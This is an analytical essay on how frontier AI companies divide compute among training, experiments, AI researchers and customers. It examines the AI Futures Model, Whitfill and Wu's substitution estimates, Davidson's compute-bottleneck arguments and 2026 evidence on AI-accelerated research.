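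Any rule that changes the shares over time assumes that the company can carry out the change. An incident at OpenAI gives a rare measurement of such a change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and those allocated to other models rose by 17%. The other models had started with about three times as many chips, so their increase made up for 85% of the drop, and total use fell by only about 2%.

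Researchers can evidently redirect chips within a week when the work is similar. That supports models in which the compute split adjusts smoothly, but only for shifts within reinforcement learning. Moving chips between research and customers may be harder, since a company has promised those customers a service and may run it on chips built for that purpose.

### Small training runs at Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the first direct evidence on the size of the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had usually been too high and that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress.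 backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. According to a reply, Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

A run of 10^26 FLOP is small for a company of Anthropic's size. At 30% of peak speed, it takes about 93 million H100-hours, which cost less than $200 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to finish the run in a little over three days, or about ten days at the lower speeds typical of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

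In Dean's schedule, the leading company puts 4 × 10^27 FLOP into the model it trains between July 2025 and February 2026, at least forty times as much. Part of the gap again comes from the definition, because Dean multiplies the company's whole stock of chips by a broad training share, but a gap this large can't come from the definition alone. Companies seem to have found more value in research and in serving customers than in very large final runs.

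Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's annual R&D spending was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A forecaster who judged OpenAI's research effort by its latest training run would have wrongly concluded that it was shrinking.

Small final training runs could also grow suddenly. If a run uses only a few days' worth of the company's compute, the company could make the next one ten times larger without buying more chips. Davidson's model allows for such a rise in the training share, but only after AI has started automating part of the economy. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with small training runs if most of the compute goes to experiments.

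### A proposal for regular disclosure

Dean has since returned to measuring the split in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown every two weeks for outside auditors to check. The aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development. The paper gives an invented example of such a breakdown: 64% for R&D that advances capabilities, 19% for customers, another 2% for customer requests whose data the company trains on, 4% for other R&D, 4% for checking for misuse, and 7% idle. The 2025 schedule had no row for idle chips. If 7% is realistic, idle chips would take up more of the company's compute than its AI researchers would.

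The published figures would be of limited use for feedback models because they combine training, experiments and AI researchers in one number. The private logs would be much more useful because they would record who or what started each job, including jobs that one agent launches for another. A company could use them to separate the chips that run its AI researchers from the chips that run the experiments those researchers set up.

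## The AI Futures Model, with constant shares

Dean's schedule for AI 2027 gave each use of compute a new share in every period. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting models behind that scenario with a single one, the AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner. It assigns fixed percentages of the leading company's compute to training, experiments and AI systems that write code.

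The simulation runs through three milestones. An Automated Coder can replace the company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A Superintelligence exceeds the best humans by more than they exceed the typical professional at almost every cognitive task. The split of compute stays the same throughout.

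The launch post doesn't list the percentages. According to the post, only some of the model's parameter values are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses. The post does give one compute share, in its definition of the first milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI system meets that definition if copies of it, running on 5% of the company's present compute, would get as much coding done as the human staff without AI. The 5% is close to the 4% to 6% that Dean assigned to AI researchers for 2026 and 2027, but it is part of a definition, not a forecast of what companies will do.

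This condition makes the date of the milestone depend on the price of running the system. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader suggested that companies might build an Automated Coder in 2031 but be unable to afford one until 2035. One author replied that, by their definition, the milestone would then fall in 2035.

### Two levels of allocation

The company in the model also has to decide which coding tasks its people and AI coders should work on, and here the authors do assume the best possible division. Kwa, of METR, set out the equations in the same comments after an hour's conversation with two of the authors. Labour on coding task i is

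$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i A_i$$

where H_i is human labour, A_i is automation compute, and η_i is the amount of labour that one unit of compute supplies on that task. The efficiency η_i is zero until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires, and then rises as a power of effective compute. The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve, as in METR's model, but this one would level off at 105%. It therefore passes 100% at some finite capability, and from then on AI systems can do every coding task.

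A CES formula combines the tasks into total coding labour:

$$L_C = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\rho_c}\, di\right)^{1/\rho_c}, \qquad \rho_c = -2$$

A value of −2 makes the tasks strong complements. If AI labour were unlimited on the automated tasks, people working on the rest would hold total labour to the following multiples of its starting level:

| Automated fraction | METR (no substitution) | AI Futures Model (ρ = −2) | Davidson (ρ = −0.5) |
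|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best division of chips among coding tasks gives more chips to the harder tasks. Suppose that AI systems do two tasks without human help and are eight times as efficient, per chip, on one as on the other. The best split puts four times as many chips on the harder task, which still gets only half as much labour as the easier one. A newly automated task, at which AI is barely competent, therefore takes a large share of the chips used for coding.

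The simulated company moves chips from one coding task to another as soon as the second becomes more valuable. But the total compute for coding doesn't respond to such changes, and the company never moves chips from coding to experiments.

### Why experiments become the limit

Two penalties for scale come next. The penalty for parallel work raises total coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as many. Experiment compute has an exponent of 0.65, so ten times the chips count as 4.5 times. The model then combines the two into experiment throughput, N:

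$$N = \left[\alpha\left(L_C^{0.5}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(X^{0.65}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

X is experiment compute and α is the labour weight, which depends on how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and no extra chips. The AI Futures Model's 90% interval for that speed is 2 to 201 times the present pace. If ρ stays at −0.155, this corresponds to labour weights from 0.10 to 0.56.

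With a labour weight of 0.3, constant experiment compute, and both inputs equal to 1 at the start, extra coding labour has these effects:

| Growth in coding labour | After the penalty for parallel work | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 32 times | 5.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 4.1 times |
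| Without limit | Without limit | 10 times |

The 32-fold row is the AI Futures Model's median estimate of the growth in coding labour by the time an Automated Coder arrives. This is surprisingly large for a milestone at which AI coders merely match the human staff. The likely reason is that people and AI systems are good at different tasks, so a few engineers who do the tasks that slow the AI systems down add far more than they could alone. Yet this growth makes research only 1.6 times as fast, while ten times as many experiment chips, with no extra coding labour, would make it 2.7 times as fast.

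In the AI Futures Model, better coding automation matters less and less as a company runs short of experiment compute. The models behind AI 2027 had counted only labour, and adding experiment compute delayed the forecast of full coding automation by about a year. Kokotajlo is less sure that compute is the only thing in short supply. He wants to study limits on serial speed, which arise because some steps have to happen one after another however many chips there are.

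### Research taste

Once coding is cheap, a company can still improve by running better experiments. In the model, research effort is throughput multiplied by taste, T, and software efficiency grows by

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = T \times N \times S^{-\beta}$$

A company whose researchers have twice the taste gets twice as much from the same chips. Taste multiplies all of throughput, so the ceiling on gains from coding labour does not apply to it.

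The AI Futures Model assumes that taste varies among human researchers as incomes do, with a long upper tail. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Measured in standard deviations, AI taste rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. AI systems choose experiments in place of every researcher they surpass, and the company's taste is the average over everyone. The gains therefore start slowly. An AI system equal to the median researcher raises the average by about 12%, while one equal to the best multiplies it by 3.4.

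Kwa questioned whether the scale continues beyond the human range. Nobody knows whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would run experiments 50 times as valuable, as the formula implies. One author pointed to a survey of 12 people in which the gain per standard deviation looked roughly constant up to the top human researchers, but cautioned against putting much weight on it.

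Better taste can speed up its own improvement. Suppose that chips and throughput are constant, and that each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste. Taste then pushes the growth rate up by a factor of 2^m each time software efficiency doubles, while harder ideas push it down by 2^β. Taste doubles after 1/m doublings of software, so each doubling of taste takes

$$2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

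times as long as the one before. If m is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and shorter, which the authors call a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. Each doubling of effective compute improved taste by 19% and made ideas 24% harder to find, so each doubling of taste took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

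The compute shares don't appear in this condition. A larger experiment share speeds up every doubling by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether each doubling is shorter than the last. Even a badly chosen share would then delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, which is one reason to keep the shares constant.

It assumes, though, that taste needs no chips of its own. In the AI Futures Model, the company uses automation compute to run AI coders, and AI judgement improves with each better-trained model without using any of that compute. *TasteVal* found that one model chose and ran experiments better when it could think for longer, which suggests that automation compute can also improve taste. A reader of the launch post objected instead that researchers learn taste from running experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on, so the supply of experiments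 should determine how fast taste improves. The formula undervalues experiment chips if the reader is right, or automation chips if the main effect is extra thinking.

### Testing the authors' defence

In the reply to Kwa, bhalstead defended the fixed shares, saying that optimal allocation would probably affect the results less than other things. bhalstead also proposed checking how many experiment chips would replace one automation chip, a number that equals one at the best split.

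The model's equations are enough to try the check on invented cases. It equals the ratio of the two elasticities multiplied by X/A, the number of experiment chips for every automation chip. The table assumes a company that always puts 10% of its research compute into AI coders and 90% into experiments, with an initial labour weight of 0.3:

| State of coding | Experiment chips that replace one automation chip |
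|---|---|
| 40% of tasks automated, with equal labour on every task | 1.1 |
| 40% automated, with ten times as much labour on each automated task | 0.02 |
| 90% automated, with ten times as much labour on each automated task | 0.2 |
| All tasks automated, total labour up 1,000-fold | 1.7 |
| All tasks automated, total labour up 1,000,000-fold | 1.0 |

The model does not pass, as its author suspected. With 40% of tasks automated and plenty of AI labour on them, another AI coder adds almost nothing because the company is waiting for people to finish the other 60%. Once every task is automated, extra automation compute raises all coding labour at once, and an automation chip becomes more valuable than an experiment chip. Its value falls again as code piles up faster than the company can test it.

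But a company can fail the check badly and lose little throughput. In the second row, the AI coders use a tenth of research compute. Even if the company could give all of that compute to experiments without losing any code, throughput would rise by only about 5%. In the fourth row, the best share for AI coders is about 16%, and moving there from 10% adds 1% to throughput. Compared with the best split, a company that put 40% into AI coders would lose 9%, and one that put in 1% would lose about a fifth. Only an extreme share lowers throughput much, so the author's guess holds up well for this part of the split.

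The sensitivity analysis for the whole model also puts other inputs first. According to Kwa's notes, the date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on METR's time horizon trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The forecast is sensitive to how fast this length doubles today, how long it must become, and whether each doubling is easier than the last. METR reports that the last of these inputs could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI taste improves. Kwa lists six other inputs that could stretch that period beyond six and a half years:

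- the distance beyond the best human researcher that AI must go to match top experts in every field
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the gap in taste between median and top researchers
- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the speed of research with unlimited coding labour
- the taste of the first Automated Coder

No compute share is on the list, but the fourth and fifth items determine the best split between coders and experiments, and the authors are very unsure of the fifth. Models with different allocation rules also give fairly similar dates. The authors report that Davidson's model, with newer data on compute and algorithms, has medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for AI that can do nearly everything, and that *GATE* gives 2034. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, a lower bar, was late 2030. The three models differ in too many ways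 for this to be strong evidence about allocation, but it fits the view that the allocation rule does not drive the dates.

The AI Futures Model leaves out a shift in research that could increase the throughput lost by keeping a constant share. Lifland expects a company with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs less experiment compute. Rewriting the software that runs on each chip might be an example, since a programmer can test the result in minutes. Suppose a fully automated company with 1,000 times its original coding labour moves to research where the labour weight is 0.5 instead of 0.3. Throughput is then 4.5 times its starting level instead of 2.4 times, and an automation chip is worth about four experiment chips if AI coders still get 10%. Lifland counts this shift as one of the two main reasons to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts, along with AI speeding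 up the design and production of chips.

### What training is worth

The check covers only AI coders and experiments. The training share is harder to judge. In this model, training compute speeds up research by improving AI taste. With Lifland's value of m, once AI systems choose all the experiments and do all the coding, 1% more training compute raises research output by about 0.25%. For a company with 1,000 times its original coding labour, 1% more experiment compute raises output by 0.52%, and 1% more automation compute raises it by 0.10%. The best split for research alone would be about 60% for experiments, 29% for training and 11% for AI coders. The simpler formulas gave a similar split for the same aim, although they used different estimates.

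It also shares their flaw of treating training as if it took effect immediately. The AI Futures Model had the same flaw until August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced an explicit simulation of the leading model's training run. Software improvements now make automated researchers better only after a new training run, so takeoff is somewhat slower. The simulation can also be used to estimate the effect of policies that slow AI development by limiting compute.

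The share of compute used for training doesn't alone determine how long a company's AI researchers wait for new methods. A company could use 10% of its compute for training by running a tenth of its chips all month or all of them for three days. Its AI researchers would get the new methods much sooner with the three-day run. Either schedule could work in a takeoff that lasts years, but in one that lasts months, a series of month-long runs would slow the feedback loop.

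Constant shares also make sudden changes in training hard to represent. Halstead warned in August that the inputs don't fully account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", presumably meaning that companies could train much larger models than they have so far. The authors have also become less comfortable with effective compute, and now display the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, partly because they doubt that a single number for training compute can still determine a model's capability.

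### Forecasts and revisions

In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. Both expected the later stages to go faster than the model predicted. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder, compared with the model's 43%.

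The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither forecaster changed his assumptions about how companies use their chips.

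The August update added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The authors prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Lifland also raised two taste parameters because of early results on research taste from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems on research tasks. If nothing else in the December calculation changed, each doubling of taste would now take 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI taste improves is higher still, and with the same β it would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore disagree about whether better taste can sustain the acceleration on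 its own.

The other new method starts from the leading company's revenue, and here the split of compute affects the forecast directly. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors extrapolate that relationship. They acknowledge that it ignores the share of compute that serves customers. If a company doubled that share and sold all the extra output at the same price, its revenue would double without any improvement in its models. A forecast based on the revenue trend would then overstate the models' capabilities by about 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used a much larger share of its compute to serve customers in 2025 than in 2024.

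## Evidence on whether researchers can replace experiments

As AI researchers need less compute to run, a company should give them a larger share of its chips if ρ is above zero. If ρ is below zero, labour loses value faster than its supply grows, so the company should shift chips to experiments.

Companies' past budgets can be used to estimate ρ, because companies also had to divide money between compute and researchers when all their researchers were people. Compute has become far cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their research money on compute, they were treating compute and people as substitutes, and if the share fell, they were treating them as complements. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used compute's share of spending to check its assumption that compute and scientists combine as Cobb-Douglas. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu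 applied a similar method to the leading AI companies.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (from 2023). For each company and year, they needed the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of research compute.

Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, and the rest come from job adverts and salary websites. The compute price is the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using, converted into dollars per FLOP.

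Research compute is the weakest variable because no company published it. Whitfill and Wu estimated it by adding up Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training runs and dividing the total by three. That ratio comes from a news report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

They then assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do, and that AI systems did no research labour before 2025. Combined with the CES formula, the rule of equal value for the last dollar gives

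$$\ln\frac{X}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where X is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond with about 10% more compute per employee, σ is one and ρ is zero. A stronger response means substitutes, and a weaker one means complements. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, with a separate constant for each company.

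Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, which uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input instead of raw compute. They calculate this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. This adds training compute to the regression as an extra variable, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs people and these experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

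Whitfill and Wu checked both versions in several ways. Except in the last row, the standard errors in brackets in the table come from simulations that allow for errors in the data. The usual standard errors for the main results are smaller, at 0.34 and 0.18.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
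| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, at which point researchers and compute are no longer substitutes. This corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, close to the AI Futures Project's median of −0.155. Both this estimate and the one for 2020 onwards are statistically consistent with Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1).

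Most forecasters put ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. This falls between the 95% ranges for σ from the two main results. The raw-compute version's range is about 1.3 to 3.9, and the frontier version's range ends at about 0.7.

### Why the two versions disagree

Both versions describe the same purchases but price an experiment differently. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of a FLOP halves, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the factor by which the price fell, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest model also grew tenfold over the same period, and a useful experiment has to grow with it. An experiment then costs five times as much, and the company runs only 0.4 times as many per researcher. The same purchases now give a σ of 0.57, because experiments per researcher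 fell by a factor of only 2.5 while their price rose fivefold.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, wrote in 2026 that the earlier findings are inconclusive and that it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute.

Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The data for raw compute are better. But adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

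The frontier version has a deeper problem, which Whitfill and Wu partly acknowledge. Research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes. If people and frontier experiments were needed in fixed proportions, companies would then have had no reason to hire. Yet Whitfill and Wu estimate that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The most likely cause of this conflict is the constant ratio of research to training compute. Training compute also appears on both sides of this regression, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly.

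Another weakness of both versions is that compute got cheaper over the same years that AI companies got richer. A company that bought chips because its investors believed in large models would look, in this regression, like one that was replacing people with chips. Whitfill and Wu warn that the growth of training runs accounts for much of the variation in the data, and that wages and demand for compute may influence each other. The method also assumes that companies chose the best mix of compute and researchers, but OpenAI's sudden expansion of AI coding in 2026 suggests that they can be far from it for a while.

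### The argument from the wider economy

Before this study, the main evidence came from other industries. Epoch AI argued that if researchers and experiments are complements, better software speeds up progress only until compute becomes the limit. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research. As an example, it used a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which Epoch AI considered low enough for a software intelligence explosion to end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

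*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates how much AI research could speed up if labour grew without limit while compute stayed constant. Research output couldn't exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ) times its starting level, where α is the labour weight and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. With Davidson's α of 0.5, the ceiling is about six times today's pace if ρ is −0.4. Economists' estimates of ρ for the whole economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson thinks the most likely range for AI research is −0.2 to 0.

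| ρ | Where it comes from | Ceiling, labour weight 0.5 | Ceiling, labour weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Near the low end of economy-wide estimates | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | Manufacturing, cited by Epoch AI | 6 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | Low end of Davidson's range | 32 | 6 |
| −0.155 | AI Futures Project's median | 88 | 10 |
| −0.1 | Middle of Davidson's range | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | High end of Davidson's range | none | none |

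The last column shows why values of ρ should not be compared without their labour weights. With a labour weight of 0.3, the AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 gives a ceiling of ten. Davidson would get that ceiling only from a ρ of −0.3, well outside Davidson's preferred range, even though −0.155 on its own appears to agree with Davidson.

One of Davidson's replies to the argument from manufacturing is that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. During a software intelligence explosion, that ratio would change by several powers of ten, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust −0.4, and an equally good reason to distrust any other value taken from the same kind of data, including one near zero.

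Another reply is that bottlenecks weaken over time. Economists find higher values of ρ over longer periods, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers at first but later invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. A factory might need decades to reorganise, whereas fast-thinking AI researchers might redesign their work around scarce compute in days or weeks. That could be optimistic, because a new way of doing research has to be tested, and if the tests require large experiments, scarce compute limits reorganising too.

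The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for their quality. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If ρ is −0.4, six times is also the most that an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress. If both figures are right, replacing average staff with excellent staff would provide all the speed-up that labour ever can, which seems very unlikely. But the survey figure comes from the guesses of eight people, and the AI Futures Model treats the quality of researchers' judgement as a separate input that ρ does not limit.

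### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's most important reply concerns whether only near-frontier experiments matter, the question that divided Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for automated researchers, so a company with a constant stock of chips can run more and more experiments at any given level of capability. The sceptic answers that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number doesn't rise. Davidson replies that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen a lot.

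That history is strong evidence against fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence against moderate complements, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Some evidence supports doubts that researchers can replace experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that practitioners see many ideas do well in small trials and then scale poorly, and that several of the most important algorithmic innovations bring different gains at small and large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If so, a team that ran only small experiments would miss part of the progress or misjudge which ideas produced it. However, *Verifying Restrictions* concludes that how far compute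 limits frontier research is "not publicly established".

Davidson also argues that research has several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers could stop bad experiments early, improve the software that surrounds a model, or tune every part of the training code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent options. For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Davidson bases this judgement on conversations with researchers and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

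Davidson also writes that it makes little difference in the early stages whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. At a labour weight of 0.5, that is true for a tenfold rise in labour, which speeds research up 2.8 times if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times if ρ is 0. After a thousandfold rise, the speed-ups are 10 and 32 times, a difference that would matter to a forecaster.

### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* interviewed AI researchers about a scenario in which a company has AI workers that can do everything a person can do at a computer, 30 times faster. The company has extra compute to run these workers, so they take none away from experiments. Each researcher recalled a project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much sooner it would have finished in this scenario.

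The researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. They also thought abundant AI labour would get more out of the same compute, through better design, smaller trials and work that needs no large experiments.

This answer is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Under Cobb-Douglas with a labour weight of 0.5, thirty times as much labour makes research 5.5 times as fast. Under a CES function with ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour makes it 5.7 times as fast. Both results are well within the range, and the scenario doesn't specify how many copies of the AI workers the company would run.

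In a later set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), sixteen transcripts mention possible limits on automated research, and compute is only one of them. One participant thought data would be the limiting factor. Two thought validation would be the hard part, because AI systems can produce plenty of ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. A company can do that with experiments or good judgement, so it remains unclear how much one can replace the other.

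Anthropic and outside forecasters also disagree about what faster staff would achieve. Tadepalli took a labour weight of 0.55 from Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES formula with strong complements, at least for changes of less than thirtyfold, and finds weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a weight of 0.55, cutting experiment compute to a fifth would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and making every employee four times as fast would multiply it by 2.15.

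Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, employees would have to work 5.3 times as fast to achieve that. Greenblatt believes the AI Futures Model would give a figure of about 8. Anthropic wrote that it would need an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, which a staff survey had put at 4.

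Taken literally, a requirement of 40 implies a much tighter bottleneck, but it doesn't determine ρ. A Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour weight of 0.25 gives 40, and so does a labour weight of 0.55 with a ρ of −0.8. The Cobb-Douglas formula sets no limit on the pace, while the second caps it at 2.7 times today's. Greenblatt suspects that the survey may have captured little more than general impressions, in which case the 40 doesn't mean much.

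### Evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence on the speed of research inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

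This seems to favour a ρ near zero, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

The result also depends on how experiment compute changed. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic expanded its R&D compute in proportion to the gain from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half. With Greenblatt's weights, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when labour and compute grow by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

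If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is almost no evidence about ρ, the substitution parameter, because ρ matters only when the ratio of labour to experiments changes, and here both would have grown together. If Anthropic's experiment compute had stayed constant instead, a doubling of the pace would be strong evidence against low ceilings, since a ρ of −1 with a labour weight of 0.5 caps the speedup at a doubling.

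Tests of AI researchers come closer to the question, but none varies labour and compute separately over a wide range. *TasteVal*, for example, varied only how much a model could think. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of chip time to find a new training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gain. The agents had compute but lacked good enough ideas, so the quality of AI labour was the limit on this task. InnovationEval tested only one task and didn't measure how a larger or smaller compute budget would have changed the result.

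Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and compares their progress, though they admit it would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

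Three answers from managers are in principle enough to work out the labour weight, ρ and the penalty for parallel work, but a doubling of researchers is too small a change to distinguish between plausible values of ρ. With a labour weight of 0.5, no parallel penalty and the same experiment compute, twice as many researchers raise output by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, and no manager can guess that precisely. With a hundred times as many researchers, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. A company could never hire enough people to run that test, but it could now give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another and the same experiment compute.

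## Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

At the leading AI companies, people still do part of the research and new chips arrive every month, which makes it hard to measure the strength of the feedback loop by itself. Many modellers therefore study a simpler case, in which AI systems do all the research, the company gets no more chips, and only the software improves. If progress keeps speeding up under these conditions, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

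Suppose the company uses 100,000 H100s to run AI researchers and 500,000 for their experiments. If the researchers find an algorithm that halves the compute each of them needs, the same 100,000 chips can run twice as many researchers. If the algorithm makes the next model more capable, the chips can run the same number of better researchers. Either way, the company gets more research labour without buying more chips, while experiment compute, measured in FLOP, stays constant.

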